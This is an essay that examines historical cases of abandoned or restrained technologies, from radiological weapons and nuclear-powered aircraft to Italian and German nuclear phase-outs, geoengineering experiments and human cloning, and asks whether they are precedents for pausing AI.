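A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, to poison people or make ground unusable. American scientists considered the idea during the Second World War, and from 1949 to 1952 the US Army tested munitions filled with radioactive tantalum at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. In the 1950s, Soviet engineers tested missile warheads carrying radioactive liquid. Britain made a smaller effort.

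The weapon could contaminate ground, but it was hard to stockpile. A material that decays quickly gives off intense radiation but soon loses its strength, while a long-lived one emits less radiation for its weight, so an army needs far more of it. The tantalum isotope used at Dugway loses half its radioactivity in about 115 days, so only about 11 per cent would be left after a year in storage. Making it also took up reactor capacity that could have produced plutonium, and the crews handling it needed heavy shielding.

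In *Death Dust* (2020), a history of the American and Soviet radiological weapons programmes, Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter give considerable weight to practical drawbacks and the lack of a clear military use. By the mid-1950s both countries had hydrogen bombs, as well as chemical weapons for denying ground to an enemy. They seem to have dropped radiological weapons mainly because they were redundant, and partly because of technical trouble. Iraq tested a radiological bomb in 1987 and also abandoned the project, though its government was not known for moral restraint.

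In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons at the disarmament talks in Geneva. The negotiations stalled, partly because Sweden and others wanted the treaty to cover attacks on nuclear power stations as well. The ban was easy for the superpowers to offer because neither had much use for the weapons, and the US Army had ended its main programme some 25 years earlier. The treaty's failure therefore doesn't show that they voluntarily gave up something they still wanted.

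### Weather modification in Vietnam

Vietnam-era weather control ended nearly five years before the convention against such warfare opened for signature, so the dates do not support Maas's claim that treaties led to its end. Between 1967 and 1972, in Operation Popeye, American aircraft flew more than 2,600 sorties to seed clouds over the supply routes from North Vietnam, aiming to lengthen the rainy season and turn the roads to mud. The flights stopped in July 1972, within days of a report on the programme in the *New York Times*. The convention opened for signature in May 1977.

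It is also unclear whether the seeding worked. Defence officials told a Senate committee in 1974 that it might have raised rainfall by up to 30 per cent in limited areas, but they had no reliable way to distinguish any extra rain from ordinary monsoon rain. Exposure and congressional anger probably made the programme hard to continue, and the United States was in any case withdrawing from the war.

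The convention is better evidence of restraint than the end of Popeye, because its members gave up hostile environmental modification with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" before anyone had a dependable weapon of that kind. However, they kept the technology. The convention allows peaceful weather modification, and several countries still seed clouds for rain.

### Teller's ten-gigaton bomb

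In 1954 Edward Teller told the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission about his largest design, a ten-gigaton bomb code-named Sundial. It would have been 200 times as powerful as the largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet device of 1961. A smaller bomb of about one gigaton would have set it off. Some of the advisers were appalled, and the physicist I. I. Rabi dismissed the talk as an advertising stunt. Alex Wellerstein reconstructs the episode in *The untold story of the world's biggest nuclear bomb* (2021).

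Sundial may well have been feasible, since a hydrogen bomb can in principle set off a larger stage. But military planners had little reason to want it. The radius of blast damage grows roughly as the cube root of the energy released, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful destroys an area only about a hundred times as large. A thousand ten-megaton bombs would release the same energy as Sundial and could devastate ten times the area. Aircraft or missiles could also carry the smaller bombs, but it was doubtful that they could carry Sundial.

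In this case, a scientist failed to persuade the government to build an enormous hydrogen bomb. Moral revulsion was part of the reaction, but the United States was building thousands of smaller hydrogen bombs at the time.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made the Tokugawa case famous with *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He described how Japanese armies adopted firearms after Portuguese traders brought them in 1543, used them on a large scale, and then largely returned to the sword under the shoguns who ruled from 1603. Perrin thought this showed that a society can choose to give up a military technology, and he had nuclear weapons in mind.

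Maas calls Tokugawa Japan's gun policy a 250-year firearms ban, which goes further than Perrin did. Perrin described gradual cutbacks, in which the shogunate licensed gunmakers and ordered fewer guns, with no single moment of abolition. Later historians dispute even that version. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) shows that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to scare off or kill animals that ate their crops. Domains also kept guns in their armouries. The government regulated who could have a gun and for what purpose.

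Japanese gun design did stagnate, and most Japanese guns were still matchlocks of an old type when American warships arrived in 1853. But after the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, the country had more than two centuries of internal peace and no serious invasion, so its rulers had little reason to pay for better weapons. They also had an interest in keeping existing guns away from potential rebels. The case shows that a secure government can control a technology and let it stagnate for a very long time, though these rulers were protecting themselves and kept their own guns.

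### Projects that flew or failed

Project West Ford reached orbit before it was dropped. A first launch in 1961 failed to disperse its needles, but in May 1963 the US Air Force released some 480 million of them, each about 1.8 centimetres long. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory then bounced radio signals off the belt between California and Massachusetts. Astronomers had objected strongly, and the American government had shown a little restraint by promising to assess the results before launching any more. By 1963, however, communications satellites were already relaying telephone calls and television, and they worked better than the needles. The objections may have helped to end the project, but it would probably have ended without them.

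The United States spent about a billion dollars over fifteen years trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground in Idaho, and a converted bomber made 47 flights carrying a working reactor that did not power the plane. They still struggled to make shielding light enough to fly and thick enough to protect the crew, and a crash would have scattered radioactive material. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, saying that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. By then, long-range missiles could do much of the work planned for it. Maas attributes the cancellation to risk concerns and cost. Both mattered, but the reason Kennedy gave was that the programme had achieved too little for the money spent.

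Maas and AI Impacts disagree about Excalibur, and neither description fits the evidence very well. The weapon would have exploded a nuclear bomb in space and channeled part of its energy through thin rods, which would have emitted beams of X-rays at enemy missiles before the blast destroyed the rods. Physicists at the Livermore laboratory tested the principle underground in Nevada during the 1980s. Critics found that the detectors had distorted some of the most encouraging measurements, and a senior manager, Roy Woodruff, protested that Teller had oversold the results to the government. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel concluded that beam weapons of this general kind needed at least another decade of intensive research. The project had lost its funding by the early 1990s.

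Maas's account is partly right, because arms control treaties would have made Excalibur hard to deploy. But the United States kept funding the research despite those treaties and stopped when the device's results were disappointing. Excalibur probably offered no gain to pass up, although AI Impacts treats it as if it did.

*Nuclear rockets and ramjets* also appear among Maas's entries, and the same checks would apply to them.

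### Two computing projects

The Soviet network OGAS, which the list includes as an early internet, had a narrower purpose. The Kyiv computer scientist Viktor Glushkov designed it as a national system of computing centres that would gather economic data from factories and help planners run the economy. Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), traces its failure to rivalry among ministries. A national network threatened officials who controlled their own data and budgets, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. In October 1970 the Politburo approved only a weaker version of the plan. Ministries then built many separate systems that did not work together.

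The technology for OGAS was at least partly within reach, and important people wanted it, but nobody stopped it out of concern for the public. OGAS is still useful to advocates of a pause as evidence that a superpower can neglect a strategic technology for reasons as ordinary as departmental jealousy. It is less useful as a guide to policy, since no one would plan an AI pause that depended on quarrels between ministers.

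DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 as a programme of about ten years and spent around a billion dollars on it. Its goals included a self-driving vehicle and a computerised assistant for fighter pilots. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell its story in *Strategic Computing* (2002). Some parts produced useful tools, but none produced machine intelligence. The programme was never clearly cut short, but DARPA moved its money towards faster computers for science and engineering. Maas describes this change in funding accurately, but that account does not show that anyone at DARPA feared what the machines might do.

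### Sorting the causes

| Project | Feasible? | Wanted by those with the means? | Main cause of the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish nuclear weapons | Yes, within a few years | Yes, until about 1960 | Deliberate restraint, with cost and American pressure |
| Other nuclear programmes that ended | Varied widely | Often only explored | Unclear as a group; includes pressure and force |
| Radiological weapons | Partly | For a few years | Redundancy |
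| Weather modification in Vietnam | Doubtful | Yes, used for five years | Unclear; the later convention was restraint |
| Ten-gigaton bomb | Probably | No | Redundancy |
| Tokugawa firearms | Yes | Less so in peacetime | Unclear; regulation, not abandonment |
| Project West Ford | Yes, worked in 1963 | Until satellites improved | Redundancy |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Not shown | Yes, for fifteen years | Cost or failure |
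| Excalibur | Not shown | Yes | Cost or failure |
| OGAS | Partly | Officials disagreed | Bureaucratic conflict |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | Not with the methods of the time | Yes | Cost or failure |

The categories overlap. The aircraft programme, for instance, would move to redundancy if one gave missiles more weight than shielding as a reason for dropping it. But no reasonable reclassification would put most of the rows under restraint, which agrees with Maas's own account of the motives.

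### Did the dropped weapons really not work?

Maas complains that people too readily assume a dropped weapon was never viable, and his point also answers readers who find the table disappointing. Sweden shows that the assumption can be wrong. If its archives had stayed closed, a sceptic could easily have supposed that a country of under eight million people had found the bomb too difficult to build. The forecasters who once predicted 20 to 25 nuclear powers made the same mistake in reverse, assuming that states able to build the bomb would do so.

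His reply should also be taken seriously because a project that stops halfway leaves technical problems unsolved, and these can later look insoluble only because nobody kept working on them. Shielding might have become lighter if the aircraft programme had run for another twenty years.

But the verdicts on the aircraft and the X-ray laser do not rest on hindsight. Kennedy gave his assessment when he cancelled the aircraft programme, and the physicists criticised Excalibur while Livermore was still testing it. The Soviet Union also gave up on nuclear aircraft, after flying a reactor on a bomber in the 1960s. If caution alone had stopped the Americans from building a workable plane, a less cautious rival would have had a good reason to continue. Both governments could have had the same scruple, but a common engineering problem is the simpler explanation.

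The managers of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had good reason to think by the early 1990s that their methods would not produce machine intelligence. Neural networks on much faster computers have since done a good deal of what the programme promised. The failure was limited to the methods and hardware of the time, so we can't infer from it whether DARPA would have held back from a version that worked.

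## Energy and climate technologies that were held back

Italy, Germany and the United States were already running reactors when they turned away from nuclear power, so it was clearly feasible. The feasibility of most of the military projects was never settled. People still dispute why the three countries turned away. The Italian and German governments closed working plants under public pressure, but American utilities mostly stopped ordering new ones, and cost may explain that just as well as fear does. Opponents stopped solar geoengineering so early that nobody knows how well it would work.

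### Italy's two referendums

Italy ran four nuclear power plants from the early 1960s. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, environmental associations, the Green party and several left-wing groups organised a referendum. About 65 per cent of the electorate voted in November 1987. The Environment & Society Portal's *Nuclear Power No Thanks* describes the referendum as one of the Italian environmental movement's rare political victories.

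Voters were asked whether the state could impose a site on an unwilling region, whether municipalities that accepted a plant should receive payments, and whether Enel, the state electricity company, could take part in nuclear projects abroad. They were not asked whether to close the plants. Between 72 and 81 per cent of valid votes went against the nuclear industry on each question.

The government went much further than the ballot required. A national energy conference had generally favoured continuing the nuclear programme, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, but ministers ended it after the vote. They closed the Latina plant in December 1987, converted an almost finished plant at Montalto di Castro to conventional fuel, and in July 1990 decided to shut the last two reactors for good. The halt became indefinite without another vote. A five-year moratorium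 expired in December 1993, but the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, recorded that the government still excluded nuclear power.

Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to reverse this with a 2009 law and proposed up to ten new reactors. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended its plans for at least a year, and in June 94 per cent of voters rejected new reactors.

The next attempt has gone further. World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) reports that the Senate gave final approval to a bill for a return to nuclear power on 23 September 2026, by 81 votes to 51. The law took effect on 15 October, but it does not authorise a plant or choose a site. The government has twelve months to write the actual rules, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). On 2 December the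 energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, told parliament that officials were still finalising the main drafts, according to ANSA's *Nucleare* (2026).

Public opinion has moved less than the vote in parliament suggests. In a June poll cited in Reuters' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni’s plan to restart nuclear power*, 51 per cent supported nuclear generation, but most people opposed a plant near their homes. Opponents want another referendum. Grandi (2026), in *Nucleare*, argues that a majority of all eligible voters, not just of those who turned out, rejected nuclear power in both 1987 and 2011. He is wrong about 1987, when between 41 and 46 per cent of eligible voters backed the winning side. But it is quite possible that nuclear power would lose a third referendum.

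Italy has gone 36 years without a working nuclear plant. The French company EDF and its Italian partners hope to have a first small reactor running there by 2035, which would make the gap 45 years. Italians have still used some nuclear electricity in that time, imported from France.

### Germany's phase-out

The German anti-nuclear movement began in the 1970s with local opposition to a nuclear plant at Wyhl, in the south-west, and grew into national organisations, including the Green Party. No company began building a reactor in Germany after 1982. The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that governed from 1998 to 2005 decided to phase out the existing reactors slowly. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision in 2010 by extending the reactors' lives.

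The Fukushima accident changed Angela Merkel's mind within days. As large protests broke out and the Greens threatened her party in state elections, she suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes and appointed an ethics commission. The commission recommended a nuclear phase-out, and parliament approved one by a large majority, with a deadline of 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed this by a few months, and the last three reactors shut down in April 2023.

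AI Impacts gives nuclear power's share of German electricity in 2010 as 30 per cent in one place and 20 per cent in another. The lower figure is about right, and it is still a large share to give up. The cost of building the reactors cannot explain the decision to give them up, because the owners had already paid it. The owners wanted to keep the reactors running, and several sued when the government changed course.

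Germany had already decided on a phase-out in a period without a major accident, so Fukushima can't be the whole explanation either. The disaster revived a policy that an organised movement had won once before. The shutdown has lasted more than three and a half years, and reversing it gets harder as the owners dismantle the plants. In October 2025 a demolition crew blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria.

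### Why American utilities stopped building

The United States never decided against nuclear power, which still supplies about a fifth of its electricity. Protesters stopped individual projects, such as a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, but never won a national ban, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

AI Impacts attributes the halt mainly to regulation. Regulators kept adding safety requirements, and changes made during construction were the most damaging because builders might have to redo finished work. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The United States has completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both at Vogtle in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024.

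AI Impacts leaves open whether campaigners meant to drive up the cost of nuclear power or regulators simply had no incentive to keep it down. The dates make a deliberate strategy less likely. Costs began to rise in the late 1960s, when the regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission, which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which critics usually blame, took over only in 1975.

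A competing explanation is that utilities would have stopped ordering reactors anyway. Before the oil crisis of 1973, American electricity demand grew by about 7 per cent a year, enough to double every ten years. Growth then slowed sharply, and at 2 per cent a year demand takes 35 years to double. Utilities now had far more capacity on order than they needed, and high interest rates made decade-long projects especially expensive. They cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978, the years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

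Safety rules were only one cause of the rising costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision, made up most of the increase. Regulation can require more engineers and supervisors, so the two explanations overlap.

Cheap gas came too late to explain what happened to American nuclear power in the 1970s, because American gas became cheap for a long period only after fracking spread in the late 2000s. It explains the years since then rather well, and AI Impacts' own arithmetic supports this. Jeffrey Heninger starts with a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour for electricity from a new American reactor, of which construction accounts for 80 per cent, or $120. South Korean firms build reactors at about a quarter of the American cost, which would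 reduce the $120 to $30 and the total to $60. Gas costs between $40 and $70, so even if American builders matched the South Koreans, new reactors would only just compete with gas unless gas plants had to pay for their pollution.

Regulation and weak demand therefore both contributed to the original halt, and I would not trust any precise estimate of how much each contributed. Since about 2009, cheap gas has probably been the main reason the halt has continued.

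### Fewer plants and slower learning

A halt in construction can also keep a technology expensive. As AI Impacts explains, manufacturers usually cut their cost per unit by a roughly constant fraction each time their total output doubles. If the first unit costs *C* and the *n*th costs *C* × *n*<sup>−*b*</sup>, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−*b*</sup>.

Suppose costs fall by 20 per cent each time an industry doubles its output. An industry that grows from 10 plants to 80 has doubled its output three times, so its costs have fallen to about 51 per cent of where they started. If opponents stop it at 20 plants, costs remain at 80 per cent. The next customer then faces a price about 56 per cent higher than it would have been, and is less likely to order. Fewer orders mean less experience, so the technology stays expensive, and people cite the expense as a reason not to build it.

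AI Impacts thinks nuclear power lost opportunities for learning after about 1970, when opposition reduced the number of plants and discouraged small experiments with new designs. This is plausible, but lost learning explains only why costs failed to fall, not why they rose ninefold.

France doesn't fit the theory well. The state built dozens of similar reactors after 1973 despite protests, but Arnulf Grubler's *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) found that construction costs rose there as well. South Korea, where costs did fall, fits better. A long building programme seems to make savings possible without guaranteeing them.

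### Restarts and data centres

An American nuclear plant that closed for financial reasons should be able to reopen with enough funding. The Palisades plant in Michigan is a good test, because its owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022 although its licence ran until 2031. Holtec, which had never operated a reactor, bought the plant to dismantle it and then decided to restart it.

Public money was a major factor in that decision. The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?* recounts that an Energy Department official sent Holtec's chief executive an outline of possible subsidies in March 2022. The department later offered a conditional loan guarantee of $1.5 billion. The Agriculture Department awarded $1.3 billion to two cooperatives that had agreed to buy the electricity, and Michigan added $300 million.

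Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026) puts the delay in restarting the plant at a year so far. Inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, and in September 2026 a fuel assembly tipped over during loading. Energy Secretary Chris Wright predicted in late October that the plant would be running before the end of the year. By 30 November all 204 fuel assemblies were in place, but the plant was still in cold shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). The operators still had to finish testing, start a chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid.

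The revival is partly due to demand from data centres, as The National's *Palisades nuclear plant will restart before end of year, Chris Wright says* (2026) notes. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google made a similar agreement in October 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Both plants still had to restart before they could supply any electricity.

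These purchases support the economic explanation for the recent American closures, because the owners changed their plans once customers and governments offered enough money. They are weaker evidence about new construction, since a restarted plant avoids most of the building cost that stopped new reactors.

### SPICE and SCoPEx

Stratospheric aerosol injection is the most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering. Aircraft or balloons would release reflective particles about 20 kilometres up to slightly reduce the sunlight reaching the ground. Researchers have tried to test the idea outdoors in two prominent experiments.

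SPICE, or Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, was a British university project. Its engineers planned to test the equipment by flying a tethered balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pumping water up a hose. The test would have released no reflective particles and would not have come near the stratosphere.

The researchers announced the test in mid-September 2011. On 26 September its public funder postponed it to allow more consultation, partly because the funder expected opposition from campaigners. Later that day the ETC Group, a technology watchdog, published an open letter against the test, too late to have caused the postponement. The team called off the test in the spring of 2012, and the lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. Jack Stilgoe, who followed the project for *Experiment Earth* (2015), also treats the cancellation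 as the scientists' own decision.

SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, was more ambitious. A Harvard team announced plans in 2017 to send a steerable balloon into the stratosphere, release up to about two kilograms of a mineral such as chalk, and fly back through the plume to measure how the particles spread and reacted. The team wanted to begin with a flight from northern Sweden in 2021 that would test the balloon and release nothing.

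In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and several Swedish environmental groups demanded that Harvard cancel the balloon flight. They objected to the technology itself, saying that it could have catastrophic consequences and that the promise of a fix might weaken efforts to cut emissions. About a month later Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden. The balloon never flew, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024.

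Protest explains why SCoPEx was stopped much better than it explains why SPICE was. The objectors to SCoPEx named a specific flight, the committee advised against it within weeks, and there was no patent dispute that could also account for the decision. No government banned either project. A university with a reputation to protect and an advisory body set up to listen to objections were enough to stop them.

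### Why small experiments matter

According to AI Impacts, opposition has held back geoengineering at three stages: publication, outdoor experiments and deployment. Scientists published one or two papers a year on it until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke an informal taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Opposition to outdoor experiments has been more effective, and it also helps prevent deployment by keeping evidence about the risks scarce.

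The obstacle sustains itself, as in the nuclear loop, but here it prevents researchers from gathering evidence instead of preventing construction from getting cheaper. Each time an experiment is blocked, the next proposal faces the same objection, that nobody has shown the technology to be safe.

Such small experiments would remove only part of the uncertainty. A flight like SCoPEx could measure whether particles clump together and how they affect ozone nearby, but not what a full programme would do to the monsoon, since a few kilograms have no detectable effect on the climate. To measure that, scientists would need a release large enough to alter the weather, and years of data to separate its effects from ordinary variation. The most serious uncertainties might therefore remain until somebody deployed the technology.

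Opponents also have a reason to object to harmless tests. In Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), the geoengineering researcher Katharine Ricke describes a "very well-founded anxiety" about what such experiments lead to. If one successful flight makes a larger one easier to approve, opponents may do best to object to the first.

Scientists remain divided over geoengineering. More than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that it was extremely unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous (Kaufman, 2025, *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*). Since 2011, the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project has formally compared how climate models respond to solar geoengineering, so scientists quoted in CleanTechnica (2026) go too far when they complain that nobody has done this. However, the models share some assumptions about particles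 that only measurements can test.

### Outdoor work since 2025

The barrier to outdoor research has weakened. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £57 million to research on cooling the climate. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the Stratosphere*, a briefing by opponents, also reports a $50 million fund from the Simons Foundation. ARIA's programme included five projects with possible outdoor experiments. In one, scientists planned to expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere on a balloon, then recover all of it for study.

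Public criticism of solar geoengineering has deterred companies less than universities. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022 without asking permission. Each flight carried less than ten grams of sulphur, about as much as an airliner emits in six seconds. Mexico announced a ban in January 2023, and the company moved its launches to the United States. Stardust, a better-funded company developing its own particles, raised $60 million in October 2025 and said it hoped to begin controlled outdoor tests in 2026.

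Some governments have instead moved to restrict geoengineering. Florida made it a crime in 2025, and the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets the same year.

AI Impacts wrote in 2023 that neither of the two outdoor attempts since 2010 had taken place. Even then, this was true only of the large academic projects, because Make Sunsets had already launched balloons and an independent British researcher had flown small ones without publicity in 2021 and 2022. For the large academic projects, the de facto moratorium on releasing particles into the stratosphere seems to have lasted about fifteen years. It depended on scientists caring what their critics thought, so it doesn't stop people who are indifferent to criticism.

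### Nuclear explosions for construction

The United States spent two decades trying to use nuclear bombs for excavation. Under Project Plowshare, it set off 27 explosions between 1961 and 1973. The Sedan test of 1962 moved about 12 million tons of Nevada soil and left a crater nearly 100 metres deep, but it also spread fallout over several states.

The Inupiat people of Point Hope and biologists hired to study the site had opposed Project Chariot, an earlier plan to blast a harbour in Alaska. Dan O'Neill tells that story in *The Firecracker Boys* (1994). The government shelved Chariot in 1962. The next year's Partial Test Ban Treaty made large excavations difficult, because it prohibited explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border. Engineers then freed natural gas from rock with underground blasts, but the gas was slightly radioactive and utilities did not want to sell it. The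 programme ended in 1977.

Safety concerns mattered, but the economics were also poor. The Soviet Union, where protesters had far less influence, carried out more than 120 such explosions and stopped only in 1988. It found some practical uses for them, including sealing gas wells that had burned out of control. Nobody has resumed the practice. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit it but has not entered into force.

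### The early electric car

In 1900 American manufacturers built more electric cars than petrol ones, about 1,575 against 936. By 1920 petrol cars had almost completely displaced electric ones. Maas attributes this to buyers coming to regard petrol cars as masculine. Virginia Scharff's *Taking the Wheel* (1991) offers some support for this, showing that manufacturers promoted electric cars to women as clean, quiet and easy to start.

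But the marketing may itself have resulted from poor batteries. A car that could travel only a few dozen miles suited short trips in town, and manufacturers assumed that women made those trips. Price also counted against electric cars, since by 1912 a petrol car could cost $650 while an electric roadster cost $1,750. The electric starter, introduced that year, removed the hand crank, one of the worst inconveniences of petrol cars.

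Commercial vehicles help to separate the explanations, since a dairy has little reason to care whether its vans seem masculine. British dairies used electric milk floats for most of the twentieth century, on short, slow rounds with many stops, while hauliers who needed range bought petrol or diesel vehicles. We would expect this pattern if batteries were the main problem. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars*, Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen (2021) find that the slow spread of the electricity grid was another practical obstacle, and that electric cars might have won much of the market if the grid had arrived fifteen or twenty years earlier.

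Petrol's early lead then grew as manufacturers gained experience and filling stations spread. Low sales of electric cars slowed their improvement, which kept sales low, even without a safety campaign or ban. Electric cars returned in large numbers only after lithium-ion batteries became cheap, and by 2024 more than one in five new cars sold worldwide was electric or a plug-in hybrid.

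## Biotechnology and medical research that was held back

Grace puts a research moratorium of a few months in the same entry as genetically modified food, which people in many countries eat every day. The biotechnology cases are easier to judge if we separate pauses, slow approvals and bans. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them in 1975. European governments have held up genetically modified crops for decades, and ethics committees have made researchers wary of deliberately infecting volunteers, but the crops are still grown and the studies still run on some scale. Most laws against cloning people or starting pregnancies with edited embryos have no end date.

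### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and they usually copy it inside bacteria. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 can cause tumours in animals. When Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted her supervisor, Paul Berg, and insisted that the work stop.

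According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz then gave up the experiment, although Berg at first saw no real danger in it. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy toad DNA in bacteria. Toad DNA was less worrying than a tumour virus, but the result suggested that researchers could soon move almost any gene this way.

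In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. Both had helped to raise the alarm, so they are not neutral witnesses, but no breach seems to have come to light.

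The Asilomar conference, held in California in February 1975, ended the pause after about seven months, though people often remember it as the pause itself. The scientists there decided that the work should resume under strict rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: researchers should plan containment as part of an experiment, and the strictness of the containment should match the estimated risk.

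In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines that prohibited some experiments and required others to use secure laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, because it funded the vast majority of the research. The guidelines included a way to amend them, and the NIH loosened them as evidence of harm failed to appear. By 1995, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes European biologists' own advisory committee, which operated from 1975 to 1980.

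The pause barely delayed the industry. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. American regulators approved Genentech's human insulin in 1982. Products took longer to arrive than scientists had predicted at Asilomar, but Berg and Singer attribute this to unexpected technical difficulties.

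Commercial competition strained the guidelines more than it had the moratorium. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi cites this breach as a reason to doubt that anyone was regulating the technology effectively.

The moratorium is a good precedent for a short pause among people who know one another, depend on the same funders and expect to resume work. The feared harm never appeared. Berg and Singer conclude that the scientists who saw no risk in 1975 were right, though there was little data to prove it at the time. Berg was later reluctant to say whether he regretted speaking out, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

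### Human cloning

In 1996 researchers in Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep by moving the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. President Clinton soon halted federal funding for human cloning, but the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone humans anyway. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* quotes him from 1998: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Nobody has yet produced a verified human clone.

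Dozens of countries forbid reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to create a baby. Britain banned it in 2001. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, with fewer than half of member countries voting for it. In the United States, several states ban reproductive cloning and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims authority over it, but no federal law specifically bans it, so law alone can't explain why nobody has done it.

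Cloning is still very dangerous for the offspring. The egg has to reset the chemical marks that tell a mature cell which genes to use, and when it does this badly, the pregnancy often fails or the newborn dies. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the same general method. They transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants, both cloned from fetal cells, which are easier to clone than adult cells.

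A doctor who tried to clone a person would need many egg donors and surrogates and would have to expect miscarriages and deaths. So far, the bans have forbidden something few competent doctors would attempt. Nobody knows yet whether they would hold if cloning became safe.

### Edited embryos and He Jiankui

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell so that the resulting child can pass the change on. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child was born the following year.

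Other scientists condemned the work almost at once. The girls had no disease for the editing to cure, and doctors already had a safe way to prevent a father's HIV from infecting a child. Neither twin had the exact mutation that naturally protects some people from HIV. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then made it a crime, from March 2021, to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

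Grace mentions the imprisonment as a sign that countries barely pursue the technology. That is fair, but the punishment came only after three children had been born, so the earlier rules failed to prevent the act. The prohibition has worked better since then, with no other confirmed cases.

In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has since late 2015 attached a clause to the FDA's funding that stops the agency from considering any application for a trial involving such a pregnancy.

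The technique remains unsafe as well as illegal. The editing tool CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place, and an embryo may end up as a mosaic, with the edit in only some of its cells, which a biopsy of a few cells can miss. Michael Zuccaro, Dieter Egli and colleagues (2020) found a worse problem when they tried to repair a gene that causes blindness. In about half the cases, the embryo did not mend the cut, and it often lost part or all of the chromosome. Newer tools that rewrite single letters of DNA without cutting both strands reduce that danger, but they don't rule out mosaics. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can avoid it by screening their embryos, so few need editing.

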